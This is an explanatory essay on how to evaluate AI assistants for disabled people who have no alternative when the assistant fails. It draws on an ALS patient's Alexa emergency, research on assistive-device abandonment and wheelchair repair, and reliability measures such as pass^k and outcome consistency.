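# Evaluating AI assistants for people who have no fallback when the system fails

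## What it means to have no fallback

Most people who use an AI assistant could do the task some other way if it failed, but some people with paralysis, speech loss, blindness or other disabilities could not. They rely on an assistant to call a carer, speak, read a label or switch off a light, and when it fails, they have to wait until somebody arrives or the service comes back. Developers mostly test assistants by counting how often they succeed. That count doesn't measure what users can do after a failure, which largely determines how serious the failure is for people with no fallback.

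Kristin Neva describes one such failure in *A scary incident made us rethink emergency communication methods*, a column on the website ALS News Today. Her husband, Todd, has ALS (amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles). He cannot move his limbs and needs a ventilator to breathe and talk. His night carer leaves at 5 a.m., and at 5:45 one morning the ventilator's alarm woke him. A filter had popped off, the hose had come away, and he was getting no air. He thought of shouting but feared that his wife would not hear him and that he would use up the air he had left. So he turned to Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, on the Echo Show in his bedroom.

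He asked Alexa to call his wife Neva's mobile, but she turns it off at night and the call went to voicemail. He asked for the home phone, an internet phone the couple had bought so that he could reach her, but the Echo Show started a video call to a second Echo Show in the kitchen. Then he asked for an announcement, which played on both devices too quietly for her to hear. He had Alexa set the volume to 10 and repeated the announcement, "Need help." He planned to play AC/DC at full volume if she didn't come, but Neva, already half awake, got up and reconnected the filter.

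Judging by the column, Alexa recognised all of these commands, and it would have scored close to full marks on a speech recognition test. The failures came from a switched-off phone, a rule about what "home" means in a contact list, and a volume setting. Afterwards the couple changed the phone's settings so that she could leave it on, and relabelled the internet phone as "work", which gave Todd three ways to reach her from bed. All three still depend on the same speaker and internet connection.

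### Assistants, agents and assistive devices

Some newer assistants are also AI agents, which *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) defines as systems that work with minimal oversight, break a broad goal into steps, change things outside the conversation, and handle vague instructions across different kinds of task. When Alexa raises the head of Todd Neva's bed, it changes something in the room but plans nothing, so by this definition it is an assistant but not an agent. An agent's mistake can do harm directly, whereas a chatbot's usually does harm once a person acts on it. Only four of the 30 products in the index came with published safety evaluations of the agent itself.

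Assistive technology is any device or software that lets a disabled person do something they otherwise could not do, or could not do easily. The World Health Organization's *Assistive technology* (2024) includes wheelchairs, hearing aids and speech recognition software, and reports that more than 2.5 billion people need at least one such product. That figure includes everyone who needs glasses, so it is little help in estimating how many people would have no fallback if an AI assistant failed.

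Augmentative and alternative communication, or AAC, covers the ways people communicate when they cannot rely on speech. The National Academies, in *Augmentative and Alternative Communication and Voice Products and Technologies*, estimate that 1.3% of Americans, about 4 million people, cannot reliably meet their daily needs with natural speech. Some AAC, such as signing, needs no equipment. A letter board needs only paper, and a partner reads off the letters the user points to or looks at. A speech-generating device speaks aloud what its user types or selects with a finger, a head pointer or the eyes. People who cannot point at all often use scanning, in which the device highlights one item after another and the user waits for the right one, then presses a switch. A brain-computer interface, or BCI, turns recorded brain activity into text, speech or cursor movement. The National Academies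 described BCIs mainly as research equipment in a few clinics, but researchers have since studied one in use at home.

Printed cards and letter boards never crash, but they work only when someone is there to watch the user's eyes. In *Preparing for a Respiratory Emergency*, Neva recounts an earlier emergency in the same household, when she found Todd in the bathroom unable to make a sound. He could answer her only once she thought to tell him to close his eyes for yes. The couple then printed cards listing likely requests, three to a page, and a five-by-five alphabet grid that he can spell from by blinking. In a trial run he spelled "hot dog". The ALS Association also advises people to carry a small letter board and a printed eye-gaze board.

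### Four conditions

A fallback is an alternative to the assistant when it fails. The person must be able to use it, it must get the same thing done, and it must be available where they are and in time. On the morning of the disconnected hose, each of these four conditions ruled out a possible fallback.

- **It does the same job.** The ventilator's alarm was sounding, but it often beeps while Todd sleeps, and it had not brought his wife.
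- **This person can operate it.** A telephone on the bedside table is no use to a man who cannot lift his hand.
- **It is within reach now.** The carer could have fixed the hose in seconds, and she had gone home at five.
- **It works in time.** Neva gets up at about seven, an hour and a quarter too late.

A no-fallback user is a person who has no other way to complete a given task at a given time and place. Engineers who build voice assistants use "fallback" differently, to mean what the assistant does when it cannot interpret a request. It might reply "I didn't catch that," which does not help the user complete the task. *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures* (2026), a study of a health assistant on a smartwatch, traces these responses to ambiguous wording, accidental activations, transcription errors and requests for things the product does not do.

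The closest existing idea comes from research on charts. In *Playing telephone with generative models*, Elavsky and Bearfield (2025) coined "compelled reliance" for a situation in which a user has no reasonable alternative to trusting a model's output completely, such as when a blind person asks a model to describe a graph. Like having no fallback, it describes a situation rather than a trait of the person. It is narrower, though, because it is about believing an answer, and Todd Neva had no fallback even though he knew his calls were failing.

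Whether someone lacks a fallback can change within minutes. Suppose a man with ALS speaks through an eye-controlled device, and it freezes. If his carer is in the room, he can still ask to have his airway cleared by using a letter board, which is slow but meets all four conditions. Once the carer goes out, he can no longer use the board, even though it is still lying on his blanket and his diagnosis is the same. What counts as "in time" also changes as the disease progresses. In *As ALS forces change upon us*, Neva writes that until a few weeks earlier Todd could manage about 45 minutes without the ventilator, but that he now takes it off for only a few minutes at the sink. If the hose came loose, a carer who looked in every twenty minutes would have been a fallback before, but might well come too late now.

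A less obvious case is a blind traveller who needs to know which platform her train leaves from but has no phone signal. The app that describes images needs a network, as does a video call to a sighted volunteer, so she loses both in a dead spot or a network failure like the Optus outage in Australia. Whether she still has a fallback depends on where and when she is travelling. At noon in a busy station she can ask a passer-by. On an unstaffed platform at eleven at night she has nobody to ask, so she has no fallback unless her phone can read the sign without a connection.

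If an office worker without a disability is drafting an email when her assistant fails, she types it herself and loses ten minutes. But if the assistant fails when she has fifteen minutes to respond to a contract in Japanese, and neither she nor anyone nearby can read it, she has no fallback for that task. The definition ought to include her. Disability matters because it makes this situation common and extends it to everyday tasks such as drinking, turning over in bed and being understood.

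The conditions leave out the burden of using a fallback. Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter (2026), in *More Than Just Access*, interviewed 19 blind and low-vision users of generative AI, who valued it partly because it spared them from asking family and friends for small things. Waking a relative at three in the morning to read a thermostat counts as a fallback under the definition, but a person might reasonably choose to stay cold instead.

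### Stakes, habit and attachment

Having no fallback is different from facing high stakes or being used to a system. A hospital doctor who checks a dose with an assistant is making a decision that could kill someone, but she also has a reference book and a pharmacist. A paralysed person whose assistant fails to switch off the bedroom light is in no danger, but has no other way to do it. Someone who has dictated every message for five years may find typing slow and irritating, but can still type.

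Emotional reliance can be confused with having no fallback, because both kinds of user might say the same words. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used a language model to check 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that the exchanges could distort people's beliefs, values or actions. One of their scales measures "reliance and dependency", and their guidance for rating it centers on one question: "What happens when the AI is unavailable?" That question is also the right one for users with no fallback, but the evidence they accept as an answer is mostly psychological, such as panic over message limits, compulsive returning, or dismissing therapy and family as useless. In about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance, the user's other sources of support had collapsed. A separate scale measures attachment, such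 as treating the assistant as a romantic partner.

A paralysed man who gives an assistant forty commands a day to control his lights, bed and telephone would probably not be rated on that scale at all, because a first filter removes purely technical use. If his commands did pass the filter, he would score "none", because Sharma and colleagues instruct the classifier to go by explicit statements and he makes no such statements. If he one day remarked that he cannot get through the day without the assistant, he would come close to the wording they give as an example of the most severe level, even though he would mean that he needs it to operate his lights, bed and telephone.

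The scale was built for another purpose and this is no fault in it, but the remedies point in opposite directions. For someone who has dropped friends and therapist in favour of a chatbot, using it less may be the cure. The man in bed needs the assistant to keep working and a second way to get the same things done. (A person can of course be in both situations.)

### What ordinary tests take for granted

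A typical test gives an assistant a set of tasks and reports the share it completes. That share is a reasonable guide to how well people will fare if users can notice a failure, try again, do the task unaided, and switch to another product. Each of these abilities limits the harm an error does. Testers seldom state the assumption that users have them, presumably because the testers have them too.

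Mistakes are hardest to notice when the assistant replaces the sense that would catch them. Dey and colleagues point out that sighted people can see that a response has stalled or broken off, while blind people often get no signal. One participant caught a wrong measurement only because they already knew the subject. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (2026), a paper on an audio and touch map for blind readers, cites earlier research in which people who had accepted an object recogniser's answers were almost as certain of the wrong answers as of the right ones. Checking an answer means finding another person or device, or making another trip. Elavsky and Bearfield add that trusting a mostly correct system every time gives better results than doubting it every time, so a sensible user ends up accepting its errors too.

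Repeating a command takes little effort for someone who can talk freely. But Todd Neva eventually stops breathing if he speaks too loudly or too much without the ventilator, so each repeated command uses up some of the breath he is trying to restore. For a person who selects letters by scanning, a second try may take minutes. In *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026), a study of how blind people get technical help, assistants told users who had said they were blind to click the green button or the one at the top right. A sighted person sees at once that there is no green button, but the participants had to go through the whole interface with a screen reader, software that reads the screen aloud, to find out whether the instruction was wrong.

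Some AI assistants' answers, like some tests of assistants, assume that users can do the task themselves. In *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), a study of what disabled people tell AI assistants about themselves, five participants stated a physical limit that an assistant then ignored, usually by assuming a non-disabled body.

A rival service counts as a fallback only if the person can operate it. Dey and colleagues heard of unlabelled text fields and unclear buttons that stopped blind users before they could ask anything. Some participants used a tool from a company they distrusted because it was the only accessible one they had. Todd Neva's bed takes commands through Alexa, and he could not set up a different speaker without help.

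### Failure rate, delay and loss

A rough model shows how much these assumptions are worth. For a single request,

expected harm = p × T × L

where p is the chance that the request fails, T is the time to restoration (the hours from the failure until the person can do the thing again, by any means) and L is what each of those hours costs that person. Ordinary testing measures p.

Suppose an assistant fails on one request in a hundred, and two people ask it every night at eleven to switch off the bedroom light. When it fails, one of them gets up and presses the switch, which takes thirty seconds. The other cannot move and waits for a carer who comes at seven. If an hour under a bright light is equally bad for both, L is 1. The first person's expected loss is then 0.01 × 30 seconds, or 0.3 seconds of unwanted light per request. The second person's is 0.01 × 8 hours, or 4.8 minutes, 960 times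 as much. Over a year, the expected loss is just under two minutes for the first person and about 29 hours for the second, although both use the same product with the same score.

The developer would have to reduce the failure rate to one in 96,000 to close that gap through reliability alone. If the user can press a buzzer, a carer who answers it within ten minutes cuts the loss 48-fold without any change to the assistant.

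The model treats loss as building up evenly, which is about right for a lit bedroom but badly wrong for a ventilator hose, where the first minutes do little harm and a few more can be fatal. For tasks like that, the number to estimate is the chance that T runs past the deadline. The model also leaves out retries. Multiplying the failure rates of single attempts would account for them only if the attempts failed independently. At a failure rate of one in a hundred, three failures in a row would then happen once in a million times. But Todd Neva's first three attempts failed in one morning, and most likely would have failed on any other morning, because the switched-off phone, the contact rule and the low volume were all in place before he woke. The formula does cover unnoticed failures, because T starts at the failure and so includes the hours a blind person spends trusting a misread label.

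### What disabled users report

The best recent evidence on how disabled Americans use AI comes from *The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026), an American Foundation for the Blind survey of 1,735 adults who used AI at least occasionally. The survey took place between July and October 2025, and 1,070 of the respondents had a disability or health condition. Voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa were the most common form of AI, used by 88% of respondents, with similar rates among people with and without disabilities. Disabled people used them for a wider range of tasks. Among voice assistant users, 82% of blind and low-vision respondents dictated messages, compared with 54% of sighted respondents. Disabled respondents were also more likely to use AI to describe images (44%, compared with 26% of those without disabilities).

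The survey also covered mistakes that had hurt people or made their lives harder. For voice assistants, 121 disabled and 76 non-disabled respondents described such a mistake, about 11% of each group, but their accounts differed more than the rates. People with speech disabilities and deaf people had particular trouble with being misunderstood and having to repeat themselves. A respondent with a stutter explained that the system treats a pause as the end of the command. Another respondent's screen reader and voice assistant changed how they worked during an update, which was "extremely stressful and involved an emergency."

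Among people who used image descriptions, 91 disabled users (roughly 19%) and 15 non-disabled users (roughly 9%) reported harm. Heavier use could explain some of that difference. One person asked an AI tool for the directions on a tube of ointment and was told to chew four tablets twice a day. The answer was absurd enough to reveal the error, but a plausible wrong dose would not have been.

Disabled users were more likely than others to rate image descriptions "mostly accurate" (56% to 46%), but less likely to rate captions that way (51% to 59%). Silverman and colleagues infer that disabled people detect errors in captions more easily than errors in image descriptions. Blind users may also have found better tools, but the inference fits the interview studies' findings about noticing errors.

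The survey has much less data on the people with the fewest alternatives. Only 159 respondents reported a physical disability and 31 a speech disability. Silverman and colleagues do not report how many people, in any group, had another way to do the task when the AI failed.

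## Abandonment and breakdown in assistive technology research

Rehabilitation researchers have studied for decades what happens to wheelchairs, hearing aids and speech-generating devices once people take them home. A device can perform well in a clinic and then fail its user at home, a problem that AI assistants share, although most of this research predates them. The researchers have mainly counted the devices that people stop using and the devices that break.

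### How many devices people abandon

Later papers still rely on a survey by Phillips and Zhao (1993), who asked 227 adults with various disabilities how they had chosen and obtained their assistive devices, how well the devices performed, and whether they still used them. The respondents had completely abandoned 29.3% of the devices. They abandoned mobility aids more often than other devices, and abandonment was highest in the first year and after five years of use.

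Four factors were associated with abandonment: nobody had considered the user's opinion when choosing the device, the device was easy to get, it performed poorly, and the user's needs or priorities had changed. Changed needs had the strongest association, according to *Assistive Technology Abandonment* (Petrie, Carmien and Lewis, 2018). Devices that were easy to get may have been chosen with little thought about whether they suited the person. All four factors are correlations in survey answers, so they cannot prove that consulting users would have kept more devices in use.

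A smaller survey found a similar pattern among students. For *Assistive Technology Use and Abandonment among College Students with Disabilities*, Riemer-Reiss and Wacker telephoned 53 students, who had used 134 devices and abandoned 51 of them. Mobility aids again made up the largest group of abandoned devices, with 16. The students had given up six wheelchairs and were using only four. But just one in five of the students approached took part, and the interviewers did not ask why anyone had stopped using a device. Nobody reported abandoning a hearing device, and the researchers suspect that students who could not manage a telephone call had not volunteered. A study of voice assistants that interviewed people by voice would likewise miss those who could not manage a spoken interview.

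Newer figures are mostly lower, but they cover shorter periods. In an Italian survey of 749 people, 17.9% had abandoned their device within seven months, and 40% of those had never used it. *Abandonment of assistive products* (2018) reports a rate of 19.38% from interviews at one rehabilitation centre. The literature review *Design and assistive technology* gives "up to 30%" within a year. That is close to Phillips and Zhao's 29.3%, although theirs was not a one-year rate.

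Researchers also sometimes cite old abandonment rates as current. In *From abandonment to adoption*, Barak Ventura, Hamilton-Fletcher and Rizzo (2026) call the research on abandonment "limited and outdated", but then offer a rate of up to 78% for hearing aids as a contemporary comparison. Petrie and colleagues cite publications from 1996 and 1999 for the same figure. There is hardly any data on the abandonment of AI-based aids. Barak Ventura and colleagues hypothesize that blind people abandon apps at high rates because developers release so many of them with so little training, and ask for long-term studies and usage logs to test this.

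### Why a device goes unused

A person who recovers from a stroke and stops using a walker for good has abandoned it, even though nothing has gone wrong. For *Nonuse and Nonpurchase of Assistive Devices After Stroke*, Ro, An and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten Korean adults, who had been disabled for about 14 years on average, about every device they had used. The participants had stopped using all nine of their standing frames, all five walkers and eight of ten manual wheelchairs. The only recorded reason for giving up the walkers was recovery. For the frames and wheelchairs, the reasons were recovery along with cost, bulk or a switch to another device.

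Four of six people had stopped wearing an ankle-foot orthosis, a brace that holds the foot in position, mainly because the paralysed leg kept changing and the brace no longer fitted. Ro and colleagues therefore use "abandonment" for a mismatch between device and person, and "discontinuation" when the need has gone. They could not always tell the two apart, probably because the ten people and their carers were recalling events from more than a decade earlier. Petrie and colleagues describe another harmless case, in which blind people stopped carrying special gadgets that announced the colour of clothes once phone apps could do the job.

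An abandonment rate can hide the opposite problem too, of people who carry on with a device that no longer works properly. *A Goal-Directed Program for Wheelchair Use for Children and Young People*, a study of young people with cerebral palsy in Uganda, has enough detail to separate the cases. At follow-up, 13 of 23 participants still used their wheelchairs. The other ten had stopped for these reasons:

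| Situation | Participants | What it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The chair had broken | 4 | Breakdown |
| The chair had become too small | 2 | Poor fit with changed needs |
| The child was unhappy in a usable chair | 2 | Abandonment of a working device |
| The child had started walking | 1 | No further need |
| The chair was at the grandparents' home | 1 | Non-use, possibly temporary |

The researchers inspected 21 of the chairs and judged only eight in good condition, so at least five of the 13 chairs in use needed repair. Families had not repaired them because they lacked the money, the parts or anyone who could do the work. Measuring success by the usage rate, 13 out of 23, would count the children in faulty chairs as successes and the child who learned to walk as a failure.

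Those children are examples of forced continued use, in which someone keeps using a faulty or unsuitable device because nothing better is available. This also happens in rich countries. Smith (2026), a radio reporter, walked through Boston with Franklin Pineda-Lopez, whose wheelchair had a wobbly, clicking wheel. He had been waiting for a repair since February and had to keep reminding himself to slow down. A count of people still using their wheelchairs would not distinguish him from a satisfied user.

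### How often devices break

Speech-generating devices fail early and unpredictably. A reliability study of new devices found a mean time to first failure of 42.7 weeks, and at least 40% needed a repair within the first year. The parts that broke most often were ordinary computer hardware, such as touch screens, wiring, main boards, batteries, memory cards and power adaptors.

The standard deviation was 41.2 weeks, almost as large as the mean, so the mean gives an individual user very little idea of when to expect trouble. A spread like that is what one would see if a device had the same chance of failing in every week of its life. On that assumption,

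chance of a failure within t weeks = 1 − e^(−t/42.7)

which comes to about 9% in the first four weeks, 50% by week 30 and 70% within a year. (The 70% is well above the 40% in the study. "At least 40%" does not exclude it, but another possibility is that the mean covers only devices that did fail, in which case it makes the devices look worse than they were.) Nobody could plan around a breakdown in week 43. A person who speaks through one of these devices needs another way to speak from the first day.

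The evidence on wheelchairs is better, because American researchers have repeated much the same survey at spinal cord injury centres for about twenty years. In an early round, Worobey and colleagues asked 726 wheelchair users about repairs and breakdowns in the previous six months. They asked whether a breakdown had left users stranded or injured, or made them miss work, school or a medical appointment (SCIRE Project, *Falls Accidents Repair and Maintenance Issues with Adverse Effects*, 2024). According to *The Relationship Between Social Participation And Wheelchair Breakdowns*, 52.6% had needed repairs and 32.3% had suffered at least one of these consequences. Both were significantly more common than in 2004–2006.

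In a later survey round of 591 people who spent over 40 hours a week in a wheelchair, 377 (64%) had needed a repair within six months. Of those, 104 suffered a bad consequence and 69 were stranded. In another round, 310 of 533 users reported repairs, and 127 of those had at least one bad consequence. Harvard Health's *Millions rely on wheelchairs for mobility, but repair delays are hurting users* reports that 27% of that group were stranded inside their homes, 12% were stuck in bed and 9% were stranded outside. The consequences lasted a median of five days. The odds of suffering one were about twice as high for users of power chairs as for others, and were also higher for Black users and people with public insurance. The samples differ too much to show a trend, but in every round more than half of the users needed a repair within six months.

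A broken caster, one of the small swivelling front wheels on a wheelchair, can tip the user out. *Community-based wheelchair caster failures call for improvements in quality* attributes 27% of wheelchair failures to casters. It also cites a US Veterans Health Administration report in which about 40% of wheelchair repairs took more than a month and one caster repair took 210 days.

In *Wheelchair Repairs*, Worobey, Canter and colleagues (2025) looked at delay more closely, using answers from 301 people who had needed at least one repair. The median wait was 14 days. Among these people, 76% had received all the repairs they needed, 7% some and 14% none. The most common reason for an unfinished repair was that the user had contacted the supplier and the supplier had not done the work. If the median covers only finished repairs, it understates the typical wait because it leaves out the longest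 waits. People who relied on suppliers reported every type of consequence except injury more often than people whose chairs were repaired by someone else. This may be because suppliers are slow or because they get the worst breakdowns.

Repair waits also seem to vary widely. In a 2022 survey of 141 wheelchair users by the consumer group PIRG, 40% reported waiting seven weeks or longer, according to Mother Jones' *Wheelchair Users Are Finally Winning the Right to Repair* (2025). The two companies that dominate the American power wheelchair market acknowledged delays but told the magazine that fast repairs were the norm.

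If a device runs for 42.7 weeks between failures and each repair takes two weeks, it is out of action for 4.5% of the time, or about 16 days a year. If each repair takes seven weeks, it is out of action for about 51 days a year, even though it runs just as long between failures.

Time to restoration can be shorter than repair time if the person has a spare wheelchair. Worobey and colleagues list "being forced to use a backup wheelchair" among the most common consequences of a breakdown, alongside confinement at home, but a usable backup would be a large improvement for someone with no fallback. The backup may still be a poor substitute. Andrea Higgins came to a protest in Boston in July 2026 in her spare chair because her main one had been out of use with broken tires since May. She told GBH News that the situation was like "cutting off my legs" (*Disability advocates rally in Boston for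 faster wheelchair repairs*, 2026).

### What AAC users say about breakdowns

Breakdown is a common complaint among people who speak through a device. *Barriers and facilitators to use of high technology augmentative and alternative communication* (Baxter, Enderby and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 27 papers on the views of users, families and staff. Eleven of those papers described unreliable devices. Some users called a breakdown "a disaster". Others said repeated failures had stopped them from learning to use the device properly.

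Surveys differ on how often devices break down. In a survey of 69 Israeli families, 47% of parents said that breakdowns happened "all the time", and another 17% said "usually". In a survey of 100 American parents, only 11% agreed that the device needed repair too often, and 60% disagreed. These questions measure different things, since a parent may accept frequent breakdowns if somebody fixes them quickly. Both surveys are more than twenty years old, so neither shows how reliable devices are now.

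Getting help was also a problem. Of 18 Irish adults with cerebral palsy, seven turned to their speech therapist for maintenance and six had nobody to contact. Teachers in another study complained that there were no loan devices for pupils whose own were away for repair. Without one, a child may be unable to say anything that needs more than a gesture or a communication board until their own device comes back.

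One breakdown may also remove several abilities at once. Broomfield, Harrop and colleagues (2022), in *A qualitative evidence synthesis of the experiences and perspectives of communicating*, drew together 19 papers with the views of 204 AAC users. One user's device, which they called "my voice and arms", also operated a computer and household appliances and held an address book, diary and chequebook. When such a device fails, its owner cannot use it to look up the repairer's number or telephone to report the fault. Someone whose assistant controls the lights, bed and telephone is in the same position.

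### Why continued use is a poor measure of success

The usual response to high abandonment is to aim for sustained use. Barak Ventura and colleagues describe sustained daily use as the hallmark of successful assistive technology, and their proposed indicators for new products include the share of people still using them after 30, 90 and 365 days. Baxter and colleagues suggest that ongoing use in real life may be the only outcome that matters. This makes sense because a device that scores well in a laboratory but then goes unused has helped nobody. In practice, though, Petrie and colleagues find that the only evidence that a clinician chose the right device is often that the user has not abandoned it.

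Retention, the share of people who keep using a product, measures quality when dissatisfied people can leave. People decide whether to leave by comparing the device with their alternatives. A wheelchair user quoted in the trade magazine DIRECTIONS (2026) pointed out that a car owner who gets bad service can "go somewhere else". Someone whose only alternative is staying in bed will put up with much worse service.

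Suppose 200 people use an assistant to control their lights, and only half of them can reach a switch. The assistant works badly for 30% of each half. If everyone who is badly served and can reach a switch gives up on the assistant, retention is 70% in that half and 100% in the other, so the people with no fallback appear to be the most satisfied users. If an update then doubles the number of them who are badly served, from 30 to 60, their retention is still 100%. Giving them all a switch they can operate would lower their retention, even though they would be better off.

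The closest real case is *Acceptance of Augmentative and Alternative Communication Technology*, in which Ball, Beukelman and Pattee followed 50 people with ALS over four years. Forty-eight accepted a high-technology device, three of them after a delay, and none of the 48 later stopped using it. That is far below the 29.3% abandonment rate in Phillips and Zhao, and the lack of an alternative is one possible explanation.

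There are other explanations. The service was unusually good. A clinician saw patients every quarter, let them try several devices and take a favourite home for about a week, and adapted the equipment as they lost movement. People with ALS also do not recover, so nobody could stop because they no longer needed a device. At some point 80 to 95% of them can no longer meet their daily needs with natural speech, according to *Communication Support for People with ALS* (Beukelman, Fager and Nordness, 2011). The definition was generous as well, since Ball and colleagues did not count anyone who stopped in the last two months of life. The study cannot separate these explanations, and it did not measure how often the devices failed.

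People who lose their speech do not always accept a device, either. Ball and colleagues cite a Toronto clinic where 27% of 126 people with ALS declined AAC. In their own study, the three patients who delayed had been unable to speak for at least six months before they got their equipment. So having no alternative does not guarantee that people will use a device. They can also give up the activity, as the four Ugandan participants with broken chairs presumably had to for many of their journeys. That may be part of why mobility aids top the lists of abandoned devices even though few people can easily replace a wheelchair. Riemer-Reiss and Wacker suggest the cost and difficulty of repairs as one reason.

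This makes retention ambiguous for someone with no fallback. People may keep using a device because it works or because they have nothing else, and those who stop may have recovered, found a better device or gone without. A direct test would compare people with and without a fallback who use the same device and experience the same rate of failure. None of these studies recorded who had a fallback, so the argument is supported only by reasoning and by cases such as Pineda-Lopez's.

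### Complaints and satisfaction scales

People who cannot leave still complain, so a defender of retention could argue that the problem would come to light anyway. Higgins and her fellow protesters, for example, were still using wheelchairs. In the Korean national survey that Ro and colleagues analysed, stroke survivors who explained why they were dissatisfied with a device they were using most often blamed poor durability (52.2%).

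The best-known standard tool for collecting such complaints is the Quebec User Evaluation of Satisfaction with Assistive Technology, or QUEST. Users rate twelve items from 1 (not satisfied at all) to 5 (very satisfied). Eight are about the device, including its safety, durability and ease of use, and four are about the service around it, including repairs and follow-up. Someone who uses a wheelchair every day can still give its durability a 1.

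Ratings of this kind do pick up dissatisfaction among people with few alternatives. *Is any wheelchair better than no wheelchair?*, a study from Zimbabwe, reports frequent mechanical failures and much lower satisfaction with repairs than studies in richer countries had found. Only 33% of users were satisfied with follow-up services. Users reported this dissatisfaction even though many of them would have had difficulty getting another chair. The reply is therefore partly right. Retention is misleading on its own, but asking people how well the device serves them corrects much of the error.

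Asking users also has limits, especially when they communicate through the device being evaluated. When Broomfield and colleagues wrote their review, nobody had validated a questionnaire for measuring the outcomes of AAC from its users' viewpoint. Sometimes other people answer for the users, as in one trial of a device for three children, where mothers and teachers filled in the QUEST. Satisfaction scores also sum up a whole period, so a 2 for durability could mean an afternoon without the device or a month in bed. The wheelchair surveys are more informative here because they record what happened and for how long.

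To record events closer to when they occur, Petrie and colleagues built two phone apps. One asks wheelchair, walker and prosthesis users seven times a day what they are doing and whether their equipment is giving trouble. The other lets them report a problem on the spot. In pilot runs, some phones in power-saving mode delayed the questions or never showed them. An AI assistant would pose a harder problem if it were the user's only way to operate the phone, because the user couldn't report its failure. The hours when it worked worst would then be missing from the data unless something else recorded them.

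Software can also get worse for a particular person without breaking. In *Employment-Related Assistive Technology Needs in Autistic Adults*, one respondent had stopped using a technology partly because "the updates made it less user-friendly for my needs". A wheelchair stays the same while its user's body changes, but an AI assistant can change in the same month as its user, so if it suits someone in March, that is only weak evidence that it will suit them in June.

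Tests of AI assistants, which mostly stop at a count of successes, seldom capture any of this.

| What assistive technology researchers measure | Example | What tests of AI assistants usually report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to first failure | New speech-generating devices ran for a mean of 42.7 weeks | The share of tasks completed, sometimes over several tries, but not how long one person can use the assistant before it fails |
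| Repair time | Worobey and colleagues found a median wait of 14 days, and 14% of users had received no repairs | How long a task takes; the clock stops when the task fails |
| Consequence of breakdown | Of wheelchair users who suffered a consequence, 12% were stuck in bed, according to Harvard Health | One failed task, whether the user would have lost ten seconds or a night |
| Fit with changing needs | Four of six people interviewed by Ro and colleagues had stopped wearing a leg brace, chiefly because of poor fit | A score for each new version of the assistant on the same tasks, without following any one user as their abilities change |

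## Reliability for one person over many days

Developers usually measure an assistant's success rate over a large set of tasks, which gives an average that no single user experiences. One person makes a few dozen requests a day, mostly the same ones, and has to deal with whichever fail. How bad that is depends on how many requests the person makes and whether the failures are scattered or recur on the same task.

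### Forty requests a day

Suppose a paralysed man makes 40 requests a day to control his lights, bed, telephone and television. If each request succeeds with probability q, and one failure makes another no more likely, then

chance of a day without a failure = q^40

| Success rate per request | Days without a failure | Failures in a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 1.5% | 1,460 |
| 99% | 67% | 146 |
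| 99.9% | 96% | 15 |
| 99.99% | 99.6% | 1.5 |

If the assistant succeeds on 99% of requests, the man who makes 40 requests a day will have at least one failure on about one day in three. At 99.9%, that falls to about one day in 25. Someone who makes only four requests a day gets 96% of days without a failure from the 99% assistant, so the man needs a failure rate ten times lower to have as many days without a failure. To have only one bad day in a hundred, he would need a success rate of 99.975%, or one failure in about 4,000 requests, and confirming that rate would take a very large test.

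The calculation assumes that failures are scattered at random. The 146 failures a year could instead all come from a four-day outage. Then 99% of the man's days would be trouble-free, though the assistant's success rate would be the same. He might still prefer the scattered failures, since a light that stays on overnight or a call that fails now and then is easier to cope with than four days without a telephone.

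### When a second try helps

Many of those failures would hardly matter if the man could ask again. If failures are independent and 1 request in 100 fails, a request and its retry both fail 1 time in 10,000. Allowing a single retry then raises the share of days without an unresolved failure from 67% to 99.6%. Failures caused by a cough in the middle of a command or a momentary network fault are roughly independent, as are some of those caused by random variation in a language model's output.

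A retry does nothing about a cause that is still there a moment later, such as Kristin Neva's switched-off phone. Let c be the chance that a lasting cause blocks a request, and r the chance that any one attempt fails at random. Then

chance that all k tries fail = c + (1 − c) × r^k

As k grows, the second term approaches zero and only c remains. If half of a 99% reliable assistant's failures are lasting and half are random, c and r are each about 0.005. With one retry, the man then has no unresolved failures on 82% of days, and further retries cannot raise that percentage.

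An average success rate cannot distinguish these cases. A tester has to repeat each failed request under the same conditions, including phone settings and contact list, and record whether the second try worked.

### Scoring repeated tries

Testers who run each task several times can score the results in two opposite ways. The measure called pass@k is the share of tasks on which a system succeeds at least once in k tries, while pass^k is the share on which it succeeds in all k. For a single task with success rate p and independent tries, the chances are

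at least one success in k tries = 1 − (1 − p)^k

success in all k tries = p^k

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.9, the chance of at least one success in k = 5 independent attempts is 0.99999, but the chance that all five succeed is only 0.59.

Pass@5, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds, is a good measure for a programmer who can generate five versions of a program, run them all and keep one that works. It suits users who can tell a good result from a bad one and lose little from the failures. A blind person who asks five times for the dose on a medicine label may hear two different answers and have no way to choose between them. Pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, is a much better measure for this person, but it is too strict for someone who asks an assistant to turn off a light, can see that it is still on and can easily ask again.

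Outcome consistency measures how far repeated tries at the same task all succeed or all fail. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, define it as

outcome consistency = the mean over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of tries at a task that succeeded. A task that always succeeds scores 1, and so does a task that always fails. A task that succeeds half the time scores 0. The formula comes from the variance of a yes-or-no result, p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 at p = 0.5. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)².

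The score is too high when a task is run only a few times. If a task's true success rate is 50% and a tester runs it five times, some batches will be lopsided by chance, and the score will average 0.2 instead of 0.

### Two assistants with the same average

Two assistants can both average 90% on the same ten tasks in different ways. An erratic assistant succeeds on nine tries in ten at every task, while an incomplete one always succeeds at nine of the tasks and never at the tenth.

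| | Erratic assistant | Incomplete assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 1 |
| pass^5 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| pass@5 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Success at the tenth task within three tries, if tries are independent | 99.9% | 0% |

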